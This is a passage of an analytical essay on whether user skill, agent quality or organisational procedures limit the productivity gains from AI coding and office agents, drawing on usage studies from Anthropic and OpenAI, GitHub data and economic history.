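| Early users' lead grows | 1 | 5 | 4 | 15 |

If weak agents are the whole problem, skilled users now get only slightly better results than unskilled ones, and an upgrade would help both about equally. Training users would achieve little today, and use would rise after an upgrade even without training. Patel's argument is less definite about models that improve but still fall short of an employee, since skilled users might get more out of those for a while.

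If users need skill only temporarily, the gap between skilled and unskilled users is large now and shrinks with each good upgrade, because unskilled users gain more from it. Skill and agent quality would then be substitutes rather than the complements defined earlier. Training would pay off today only if it were quick and cheap enough to recover its cost before the next few models made it unnecessary.

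A better agent can narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled users as a ratio while widening it in hours. Suppose an upgrade raises the time an unskilled user saves from one hour to eight, and the time a skilled user saves from five hours to fourteen. The ratio falls from five to less than two, but the difference grows from four hours to six. Someone forecasting total output needs the figures in hours.

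People also change what they delegate as agents improve. Once the agent can update the monthly report from a one-line request, the sales manager may ask it to plan next year's prices, a job with dozens of unstated choices like the one about refunds. The manager's skill would then matter for the price plan, even though it no longer mattered for the report. An experiment that gave users the same tasks before and after an upgrade would find the gap between skilled and unskilled users closing, even if that gap had reopened in the harder work they now delegate.

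## The view that organisations, not individual users, set the pace

A skilled user with a strong agent may still have to wait for her employer. Dario Amodei made this point on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, told him that talk of slow diffusion was an excuse, Amodei replied that AI's spread through the economy would be "extremely fast, but not instant".

His example was Claude Code, which is easy to install. Large companies still adopt each new product many months later than start-ups do, because they have to go through steps that don't depend on how well any developer can write a prompt. Legal, security and compliance staff have to approve the product, and somebody has to set it up for everyone. Executives have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will get it.

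The comparison doesn't hold skill constant, though. The early adopters Amodei described are start-ups and developers "who are on Twitter all the time", and they have probably practised more with AI than developers at a food distributor. Amodei also sells the product, so he has a reason to blame his customers' procedures. But he does act on his belief by limiting how much computing capacity Anthropic buys. He thinks that once AI matches "a country of geniuses", trillions of dollars in revenue could take another year or two to arrive, or at a stretch five, and that misjudging the date by a year could bankrupt the company.

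Some of the obstacles Amodei listed are partly matters of skill. An agent may be of little use to a firm until an old program that checks the firm's software before release is rewritten. Amodei said the model can do the rewriting, but someone has to tell it to. An employee who thought to ask, and had the authority, could remove that obstacle.

### The precedent of the electric factory

Economists wondered why computers had done so little for productivity, and the economic historian Paul David responded in *Computer and Dynamo* by comparing computers with electric power. New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But according to History News Network's account of David's argument, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

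A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove its machines through shafts and belts, and its owner stacked the floors around that engine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine but kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole shift to between 1880 and 1930. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, credit the redesigned factories with the marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War. These factories saved on buildings and equipment and raised output per worker.

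According to David, the delay occurred mainly because it was unprofitable to replace steam-era factories that still worked. Training the machine operators would have done little to shorten the delay. A firm that buys agents but still requires a director to sign every report is like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old belts.

### Why output can fall first

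Reorganising a firm takes effort that official statistics mostly miss. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this distorts measured productivity. Suppose a firm has 100 staff who each produce ten reports a week, and it moves ten of them to redesigning the process. Measured output per worker falls by 10%, although the firm is building something valuable. Later the 100 staff produce 1,300 reports a week, and statisticians attribute the whole gain to productivity because they never counted the new process as capital. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, which gives its path a J shape. Adjusting for such investments related to computer hardware and software raises the paper's estimate of US total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) to 15.9% above the official level at the end of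 2017.

The J-curve doesn't show whether user skill or organisation is scarce, because the hidden investments include both training people and redesigning processes. It is also hard to refute while it is under way, since weak figures can count as the dip and strong ones as the recovery. According to Fortune (2026), Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the recovery had begun, citing revised figures that showed the United States had added only 181,000 jobs in 2025 while its economy kept growing. The economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the statistics on employment, productivity or inflation, and wrote that there might not be a J-curve.

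Evidence from individual plants is more informative. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed manufacturers with the US Census Bureau about their AI use in 2017 and 2021. A one-standard-deviation increase in a plant's AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity. For plants whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had AI expertise, the estimated loss was about 44%. The estimate was around 60% in an April 2025 draft, so the exact size is uncertain. These plants also accumulated half-finished goods, bought robots and reduced their workforces, so the losses were not just a measurement artefact. Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster than other firms.

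Two of the findings suggest that expertise was not enough. The plants behind the 44% estimate lost output even though their managers reported no shortage of AI expertise. At older plants, about half the loss came from abandoning management routines that had worked well. According to the April draft, these included reviews of performance figures with shop-floor staff, which knowing how to use the AI would not have replaced.

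In the same draft, only 12% of the plant managers surveyed said a lack of AI expertise held AI back, while 43% cited cost and 28% cited difficulty finding a use for it. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that organisational readiness was a key barrier. But these plants used AI before agents existed, for jobs such as visual inspection and sales forecasting. And a manager who can't find a use for AI may lack skill at delegation, so some of the 28% could support the individual-skill view.

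### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a general forecast on this history in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarises them as placing AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides divide progress into four stages, with an example of each: a new capability (language models), a product (an AI code editor), early adoption (individuals making simple apps) and adaptation (extreme personalisation of software). A better model directly advances only the first stage.

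Kapoor and Narayanan restated the argument in their newsletter in May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They say there are "many speed limits" between a capability and its economic effect, including the need to build products, change workflows and deal with regulation. They conclude that the sudden loss of white-collar jobs Amodei has warned of is unlikely. Amodei agrees that organisations slow AI down, but he expects it to spread faster than any earlier technology.

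Economic growth has been ordinary so far and American unemployment is below 5%, which fits their forecast. It fits Patel's view equally well, because weak agents would also leave the economy unchanged. A better test comes from their remark that an attacker misusing AI doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A freelance programmer doesn't either, so if organisations are the main limit, people who work alone should turn a new capability into finished work quickly.

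### From code to finished software

In February, Patel asked Amodei where all the new software was if coding agents were so productive. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) addressed this question three months later in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately.

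Programmers save their work in small batches called commits, propose a set of changes to a project in a pull request, and publish a finished version as a release. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types and for agents that work under the programmer's supervision.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
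| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Agents write wordy code, which inflates the first rows but not the number of releases. People also tend to adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Docker, a packaging tool without AI, shows a 23% rise in commits under the same method, so the true effects of the AI tools are probably somewhat smaller. All three kinds of tool together, including agents that work unsupervised, raise commits by 180% but releases by only 30%.

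Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with fresh effort, such as review. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and that effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the earlier stage's output rises by 1%, and σ measures how easily extra material from the earlier stage can make up for scarce effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete figures are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. One application of the formula gives a factor of 1.54 for files, and five applications give 1.09 for releases, a 9% increase, close to the 10% observed.

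If A is infinite, the same calculation gives only 9.5% more releases, so a programmer who became much better at using autocomplete to write code would publish hardly any more software. Agents did better than the formula predicts because they also help at later stages. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the model is highly simplified. Its assumption that effort at later stages stays fixed is doubtful, because programmers who save time on writing code can spend some of it on review.

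This is strong evidence that something after the writing of code limits output, but weaker evidence that organisations do. The figures come from public projects, many of which are run by people who don't need a legal department's approval. If corporate procedures were the main obstacle, these people should have avoided it. The scarce effort in the model could be a firm's review capacity, but it could equally be one programmer's skill at checking code or her free time.

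Software may also fail to find users after it is published. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have time to discover them. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, and they have no data on software that firms build for their own use, where agents may be more valuable.

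### Whether firms can change faster this time

David's explanation for the forty-year delay applies poorly to office work, because a firm can change how it prepares a sales report without demolishing a building. It can give the whole department a new instruction package, try it for a month and return to the old method if it fails. Agents can also help rewrite old software that hinders them. Amodei says some large companies now take shortcuts in their usual purchasing procedures to get Claude Code.

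However, cheap software doesn't remove every reason for delay. The director signs the sales report because someone has to answer for a wrong figure, even when the firm can easily change its workflow. The firm could let her sign only a sample of the reports, or have a second agent check the totals first, but it would have to decide how many errors it could accept. Such changes can increase review capacity, though probably more slowly than the number of drafts grows.

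New firms could avoid much of the problem by designing their work around agents from the start. McElheran and colleagues found that young firms, especially start-ups pursuing growth, fared better with industrial AI than old ones. McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play" and that the necessary changes cause friction, particularly at established firms. If start-ups can do the same work with far fewer people, established firms will have to reorganise or lose customers, which limits how long they can delay.

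How soon that happens depends on the industry. A start-up can write accounting software in a few weeks, but it may need years to win the trust of hospitals or obtain a banking licence. It may also struggle to find users, as did thousands of the new developers counted in the app figures. Competition from new firms will probably speed up adoption first in software and marketing, where customers can switch easily, and much later in medicine or banking.

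### Telling the two views apart

A firm could test the two views by varying skill and procedures separately. In the earlier example, the director can sign only five reports a week. If her department's agents produce eight usable reports and training raises that to twelve, the department still issues five. If the firm instead lets managers sign routine reports, the department issues eight without any training, and with both changes it issues twelve. A trial of training alone would show no benefit, and its organisers might wrongly conclude that skill was worthless. To avoid that mistake, the firm needs four groups of departments: one with training, one with simpler approval, one with both and one with neither.

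Firms could learn much about what slows their use of agents without an experiment, by recording where work waits. A growing pile of finished drafts suggests a shortage of reviewers. If users keep rewriting their requests and discarding the results, the problem is more likely to be users' lack of skill or a weak agent. Long waits for access to files suggest a problem with permissions.

Economists could also follow people who change employers. If output with agents depends mainly on individual skill, someone who did well at one firm should soon do well at the next. If it depends on the firm, her results should move towards those of her new colleagues. Two things could distort the results: skilled people may choose firms that give them more freedom, and movers may have to abandon the set-ups they built. Economists could also compare business and personal accounts where usage logs separate them,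 but this is a rougher test because people bring different tasks to each.

The easiest way to distinguish these explanations is by when output rises. Individual learning should raise it gradually from the day each person starts, while a new permission should raise it across a firm on the day it takes effect. A better model should raise it for everyone at once, regardless of experience or employer. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect on their commits declined and then levelled off over several months in 2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. They attribute the rise mainly to the better model rather than to learning. This is evidence that these developers' skill was not steadily compounding, but it leaves open how much skill they had when they began. Commits are also an early stage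 of the work, before a reviewer or legal department could slow it down.

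## How often sessions succeed for skilled and unskilled users

Anthropic's usage logs give a closer view of individual skill because they record what each person asked for and how the session went. The company published two studies of these logs in the first half of 2026. The March report compares people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, and finds that the newer users succeed about four percentage points less often on comparable tasks. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), published in June, compares people who seem to know little about their task with people who know it well, and finds a gap of at least 13 points. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the effect of user skill, because the studies measure different things and something other than skill could account for much of the gap in each.

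### Newer and longer-standing users

For the March report, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from one week in February 2026, drawn from the Claude.ai website and the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic measured experience by sign-up date, which is a crude proxy for practice. This measure treats someone who opened an account in 2024 and hardly used it as experienced, and someone who switched last month after three years of daily ChatGPT use as new.

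Anthropic uses Claude to judge whether a conversation succeeded and does not ask the user. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) introduced this method in January in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They had Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each anonymised transcript, including whether the task succeeded.

Longer-standing users succeeded about five percentage points more often. Anthropic's summary gives a relative figure, a "10% higher success rate". Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a third-party copy of the results, gives averages of 66.7% for newer users and 73.1% for longer-standing users, a difference of 6.4 points or about 10%.

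The two groups may bring different work, so Anthropic also compared them within narrow categories of requests, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies. The gap shrank to about three points. It rose to about four when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

The drop from five points to three means that longer-standing users bring more of the tasks that Claude does well. This is a little surprising, because their requests look harder. The schooling needed to understand a prompt rises by almost a year for each year since the user signed up, and Appel and colleagues found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Some of these users may have learned which tasks suit Claude. That would be skill at delegation, which comparing users on the same task fails to capture. Others may just have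 jobs that suit Claude, such as programming, and their advantage should be left out of a measure of skill.

People who have used Claude longer also go back and forth with it more and are less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction. Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that experienced users would automate more, but it now thinks the most advanced users tend to iterate. This may be less true of agents. In a later report, Anthropic found that the median conversation producing a blog post took 13 rounds in its chat and Cowork products, while the median Claude Code session producing one contained a single human prompt.

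### Whether practice explains the gap

Anthropic thinks users may be learning by doing, but it acknowledges two other explanations. Early adopters may have been more capable from the start, and people who got poor results may have left, so that only the more successful ones remain in the data.

If less successful users leave more often, that alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of all new users succeed 80% of the time, the other half succeed 55% of the time, and nobody improves. Their average is 67.5%. If a tenth of the more successful users and half of the others leave within six months, those who stay average 71.1%, which is 3.6 points higher than new users. Comparing people on the same task, as Anthropic did, wouldn't remove this effect.

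It is better to follow the same people over time. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so they would see most people from their first conversation. They had a model judge whether each conversation completed the user's task.

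Individual users' completion rates rose by only 0–2% over time, while the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. People who became heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations, so someone comparing heavy and light users at a single point in time could easily mistake this difference for the result of practice.

If Claude's users improve no faster than Copilot's did, learning accounts for at most half of Anthropic's four points. But Copilot's users may have had less to learn. At the start of the period, 62% of their conversations were simple factual look-ups, and none involved a modern agent. The completion measure is also poor, since two people who labelled the same conversations agreed on only 62% of them, which is not far above chance. Hicke and Tomlinson treat the measure as a sign of how concrete the request was.

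Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, using 140,000 chatbot sessions by 7,955 users. People settled early into their ways of expressing requests. How much they explored at the beginning was also strongly correlated with whether they kept using the chatbot, which makes it more likely that users leaving distorts Anthropic's comparison.

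These results suggest that users don't become skilled simply by using AI for longer. Nobody in these logs was being taught, so the results don't show that users can't learn. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that people may need some outside prompting to discover better uses.

### Domain expertise in coding sessions

The June study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic included only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, on a five-level scale from novice to expert.

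The rating depends on how precise the user's directions are, what she asks Claude to verify, and whether she tends to correct Claude or the reverse. It applies to the task, not the person, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she states exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices the case the script gets wrong.

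Anthropic measured success in several ways. For judged success, Claude decides from the transcript whether the user accomplished what she set out to do. Verified success also requires at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matches the request, or explicit confirmation from the user. Anthropic says a session "hits trouble" if there is clear evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a dissatisfied user. It calls a troubled session abandoned if the session fails and ends without any code.

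| Outcome | Novice | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and up) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and up) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and up) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These rates come from comparing sessions matched on kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and whether the user had a software job. Sessions without a clear goal, about 8% of the total, are left out. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate level, so a working grasp of the subject seems to give most of the benefit, with years of specialisation adding only a little.

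The measured effect of expertise depends heavily on how success is defined. Going from novice to intermediate raises the rate of verified success by 87%, but the rate of at least partial success by only 18%. Verified success is a demanding standard that even experts miss two times out of three. It probably also excludes some good results, since a session that produces a memo has no tests to pass and may end without the user saying thanks.

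The rows about trouble need more caution, partly because novices and experts get into trouble with different problems. Anthropic estimates that experts' troubled sessions are worth about twice as much on average as novices'. It suggests that this may explain part of the gap in recovery, though one would expect harder problems to lower experts' recovery rate. A more serious difficulty is that a user's complaint can itself count as trouble. If an expert objects to a small mistake and gets it fixed, the session may count as a recovery, but if a novice misses the same mistake, the session may not count as troubled at all.

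Anthropic's rating is meant to capture domain expertise, and the study doesn't measure how long anyone has worked with AI, so it doesn't show that a course on using agents would double a novice's success rate. But the rating also partly reflects skill at using agents, since giving precise directions is part of prompting well and asking for the right things to be verified is part of checking the work. An accountant who knows refunds thoroughly but types only "fix the report" would look like a novice.

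### Decisions and occupations

Another part of the June study suggests why knowing the subject might matter more than knowing how to code. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to itself. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. In the sales report example, the manager would decide that refunds don't count and Claude would decide how to write the formula.

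Researchers at Stanford University found a similar division when Anthropic let outside groups study its usage data in spring 2026. In nearly three quarters of the conversations they analysed, people set the direction and Claude assisted.

People without a software background do nearly as well as programmers, as we would expect if users mostly decide what to build. In the roughly 70% of sessions where Anthropic could infer an occupation, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 30% of the time and everyone else 26%. In sessions that produced code, the figures were 34% and 29%, and all of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group. Rates of at least partial success were almost equal, at 89% and 88%.

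Managers had the highest rate of verified success in these sessions, slightly above that of software workers. This fits Mollick's argument that directing an agent is a form of management. But managers may also be more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied, which can count as verification. And Claude inferred who was a manager partly from the transcript, so people who gave clear instructions may have been more likely to be labeled managers.

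The similar results across occupations don't show that any lawyer or salesperson could do as well. A lawyer who opens a programming tool and asks it to search a folder of contracts for missing clauses is probably more technical than most lawyers. The gap between occupations is much smaller among people who chose to use Claude Code than it would be among people whose employers told them to use it.

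The five-point gap in success between software workers and others in code-producing sessions stayed the same over the seven months, though both groups became more successful. Anthropic released better models during that time, but the users also changed, so the constant gap doesn't show that better models fail to help non-programmers catch up. Sessions by people in management, sales and law grew fastest among the non-software groups. If the newcomers were less technical than earlier users, better models may have helped non-programmers more than the constant gap suggests.

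### Reading skill and success from the same transcript

In the June study, Claude rates the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a session that goes badly can make its user look less expert. For example, if the agent keeps breaking a program for reasons unrelated to the user, her messages may shrink to "still doesn't work", and the agent may start correcting her guesses about the cause. Both would lower her rating, though she might have looked competent if the agent had got the program right at once.

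A small bias of this kind is enough to create a large gap, even if expertise has no effect. Suppose a quarter of all sessions reach verified success, regardless of the user's expertise, and Claude wrongly labels the user a novice in 5% of the successful sessions and 10% of the rest. Among the sessions labelled novice, 14% would then be verified successes, compared with 26% of the others, which is close to what Anthropic found.

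If Claude confused novices and experts regardless of how their sessions ended, the measured gap would instead be smaller than the true one, because each group would contain some members of the other. So whether Claude's errors depend on the outcome matters more than how often it makes them.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Sonnet 4.6, the model that Anthropic used, judges coding sessions that open-source developers had agreed to publish. Two people rated the success of 90 sessions from 0 to 100, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sonnet's agreement with the final human ratings was 0.60, the highest of any model tested, so it judged success about as well as another person would.

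Sonnet was much worse at judging users. Baumann and colleagues sorted users into four types, including experts who correct details and people who make vague requests. The two human raters chose the same type in 79% of sessions, but Sonnet matched the agreed human label in only 46%, the lowest score of any model. Anthropic wrote different questions for Claude and spent longer refining them, so its expertise ratings may well be more accurate. Still, this is a reason to trust Claude's ratings of success more than its ratings of expertise.

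When Anthropic checked Claude's ratings, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes in the automatic records. This confirms that Claude can identify the kind of work in a session, which is easier than judging how much the user knows. A stronger model also agreed with Claude on most sessions, but it read the same transcripts and could have been misled in the same way. Anthropic says that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. In its account of the work with outside researchers, it also says that the results depend on how a question is worded, and that errors are hard to catch because privacy rules prevent anyone from reading the conversations.

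The comparison would be much more convincing if Claude rated expertise from the opening request alone, before anything had gone right or wrong. Claude could also rate each person from earlier sessions and then test how well that rating predicts success in later ones. If the gap between novices and others remained, bad sessions could no longer explain the low ratings.

### Failures that the user doesn't notice

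Another flaw in transcripts probably makes novices look better than they are. A user who doesn't notice a mistake won't complain about it, and the conversation will seem to end well. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used models to look for failures in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. In 79% of the failures they found, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

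*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) compared users by their skill with AI rather than their domain expertise. A model rated users' fluency in about 21,000 WildChat conversations from behaviours such as refining a request or passively accepting an answer. Something went wrong in 64% of the most fluent users' conversations and 24% of the least fluent users'. The most fluent users also attempted harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent.

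The difference in what users noticed was even larger. The published rates imply that about 38% of the most fluent users' conversations contained a failure that was clear from the user's reaction, compared with only 3% for the least fluent users. Failures that drew no reaction appeared in 14% of the most fluent users' conversations and 21% of the least fluent users'. Judging success by whether the user complained would therefore greatly overstate how often the least fluent users succeed.

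Part of this contrast is true by definition, because pushing back both helps earn a user a high fluency rating and makes failures visible. WildChat is also an unusual sample. Hicke and Tomlinson found that it over-represents heavy users and automated requests, and its conversations date from 2023 to mid-2025, before agents were common.

The basic problem still applies to Claude Code. If a novice thanks Claude for a script that silently counts refunds as sales, Claude may record a success unless it spots the error. Passing tests are better evidence, but an agent can base its tests on the same misunderstanding as its code. Missed errors like these would make Anthropic's reported gap between novices and experts too small, while judging users' expertise by how their sessions turned out would make it too large. The published results offer no good way to tell which bias is larger.

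Code that a user has committed may still be bad. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of the code agents produced survived into users' commits. The share was 65% when the agent wrote practically all the committed code and 56% when user and agent wrote it together. But the code written almost entirely by agents introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line. Baumann and colleagues note that people who let the agent write everything may keep more of its code because they examine it less.

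### Evidence from outside the transcript

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago analysed tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Schulz, in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, summarises the results for Cursor. Sarkar measured experience by years of work, rather than judging it from transcripts, and measured the outcome by how often a developer accepted the agent's edits. A bad session can't change how many years someone has worked, so it can't create the correlation as it might in Anthropic's study.

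RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary of Sarkar's study, reports that an extra 6.6 years of experience went with a 6% higher acceptance rate for the agent's edits. The relationship held after Sarkar controlled for developers' role, sector and seniority. Junior developers accepted more autocomplete suggestions than senior ones did, so senior developers weren't simply more willing to accept suggestions of any kind.

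This supports Anthropic's finding that people who know the work get more from agents, but the effect looks much smaller than a doubling. The comparison is loose, because years in a profession are only a rough guide to knowledge of a particular task, and accepting an edit isn't the same as succeeding with it. Schulz suggests that experienced developers may manage the agent's context better, may be more confident in judging its code, or may have better-defined tasks, though the last of these isn't a skill.

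METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, is conducting an independent study of Anthropic's data. It was one of the outside groups in the spring, and its proposal resembled the June study. It was still analysing Claude Code sessions when Anthropic described the project in August 2026. METR sees only totals that Claude has compiled from the transcripts, so it could repeat any mistakes Claude makes in reading them. It did compare Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with times recorded in an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated. The expertise ratings need a similar comparison, for instance with a test of what users know about their subject.

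### How many more sessions could succeed

Suppose that the whole gap in the June study is due to expertise, that a fifth of sessions are rated novice (an invented share), and that the rest reach verified success 30% of the time. The overall rate is then 27%. Raising the novice rate from 15% to 28% would raise the overall rate by 2.6 points, so the same number of sessions would produce almost 10% more verified successes. If at least partial success is good enough for the user, the same change would produce only about 3% more successes.

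The published averages limit how much greater skill could raise the overall success rate, so the size of the novice group matters less than it may seem. Software workers already reach verified success in 30% of sessions and other people in 26%. If all sessions matched the 33% rate of the best-rated ones, the rate would rise by three percentage points for software workers and seven for everyone else. Successes would increase by about a tenth and a quarter, respectively, even though experts succeed more than twice as often as novices.

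Practice with AI would add even less, according to Anthropic's figures. If newer users held half of all conversations on Claude.ai and a course raised their success rate by the full four percentage points, average success would rise by two points from about 70%, a relative gain of roughly 3%. This estimate is optimistic because some of the four points are probably due to who signed up early and who stayed, rather than to practice.

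These calculations hold the tasks fixed, so they leave out anyone who would delegate more if the success rate rose. If domain expertise is what matters, a firm would do better to give the agent to its accountants than to its AI enthusiasts. It wouldn't need its best accountant, since most of the benefit comes with intermediate knowledge.

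## How differently people use the same agent

Success rates cover only the work people give an agent. The amount of work they give it varies far more, and matters just as much to the value of what agents do. The fullest evidence concerns Codex, which OpenAI released as a coding agent in April 2025 and which office workers now also use for documents, data analysis and email. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's customers on personal accounts, customers in organisations, and OpenAI's own staff.

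### Customers and staff

The figures below are for the weeks up to 11 June 2026. The first two rows cover everyone who used ChatGPT or Codex, and the last two cover only people who used Codex.

| Measure | Personal accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
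| Codex users who used an instruction package | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The first two rows imply that someone who uses Codex on a personal account generates at least 20 times as many tokens with it as the average personal user does with ChatGPT. In organisations, the ratio is about ten. A few heavy users therefore dominate the token totals. Codex accounts for 88.3% of all tokens generated by engineers in client organisations, but its share of the average engineer's tokens is only 26.8%, because many engineers don't use it at all.

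The division between ChatGPT and Codex also only roughly matches the one between chat and agents. ChatGPT used an external tool in 21.9% of its turns, and about 40% of Codex turns involved no tool.

An agent may work for an hour before it needs input from the user, who can start a second one in the meantime. Johnston and colleagues counted agents as running at once if they worked in separate threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one agent at once during the week studied, and most of the rest never ran more than two. At OpenAI, 28.6% of users had five or more running at once at some point.

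Personal users run hardly any more agents than organisational users do. If company procedures were the main thing stopping people from running several agents, the gap should be much larger. This is some evidence against that explanation, though personal users may have smaller jobs to hand over and tighter usage limits.

It is also not clear that most people should run five agents. Someone who needs one spreadsheet a week has no work for the other four, and each extra agent produces more work to check. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported that a growing number of power users feel "mentally fried" from supervising several agents. Practice may raise the number of agents a person can manage, but human attention probably limits that number well before the agents themselves do.

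### Instruction packages

In Codex, an instruction package is a folder containing a text file with the package's name, a description and the workflow to follow. The folder can also contain scripts and reference documents, such as the sales manager's script for checking totals. A plugin bundles these packages with connections to other software, such as Google Drive, so that a colleague can install everything together.

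The gap between 25.7% and 96.2% is an imperfect measure of differences in skill at scaffolding, because it counts people who use packages that come with Codex, such as one for generating images, which they didn't have to write or look for. Custom packages, which users or their firms write themselves, are a better sign of skill. OpenAI's staff use these most, and people in organisations use them considerably more than people with personal accounts. But these figures show only that somebody wrote a useful package, perhaps for a whole department.

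The share of all Codex users who used a package in a given week rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. Plugins and custom packages contributed most of the growth. This is probably because packages became easier to find and install and colleagues shared them, since it is unlikely that a fifth of users became good at scaffolding in 15 weeks. If so, differences in how well people's agents are equipped can shrink much faster than differences in skill.

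### Why OpenAI's staff are ahead

Johnston and colleagues reason that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, people with the same model would use it in similar ways. People don't, so something else must matter. This is a fair argument against blaming all of the low use on weak agents, but it doesn't show that skill is what matters, because OpenAI's staff have almost every other advantage too. They have no usage limits, their managers want them to use Codex, they get training and swap tips with colleagues, and much of their work is close to the systems they are building. They also chose to work at an AI company.

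Comparing people in the same profession removes some of the differences in their work. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI generates more than 85% of their tokens with Codex, compared with 1.9% for the average legal worker in a client organisation. So legal work can't be wholly unsuited to agents. But people with the same job title may still do different tasks, and OpenAI reports that over a quarter of its business departments' Codex use is engineering or coding. Lawyers elsewhere may also lack permission to connect an agent to client files.

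The kind of work people do also matters to how much they use agents outside OpenAI. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) estimates agent adoption by occupation from configuration files that people publish on GitHub. Adoption is more closely associated with whether current AI tools can handle an occupation's tasks than with its wages or education. It is lower in occupations that require a master's degree or more than in those that require a bachelor's. Education is a poor proxy for skill with agents, and people who publish on GitHub are an unusual group. Still, the result suggests that many people delegate little because they have little suitable work.

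Use varies even among people with the same employer and the same tools. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, which requires running several agents at once. Price and permission can't explain much of a 28-fold gap inside one company. The type of job can still explain some of it, since a researcher may leave long experiments running while a recruiter has nothing comparable to start.

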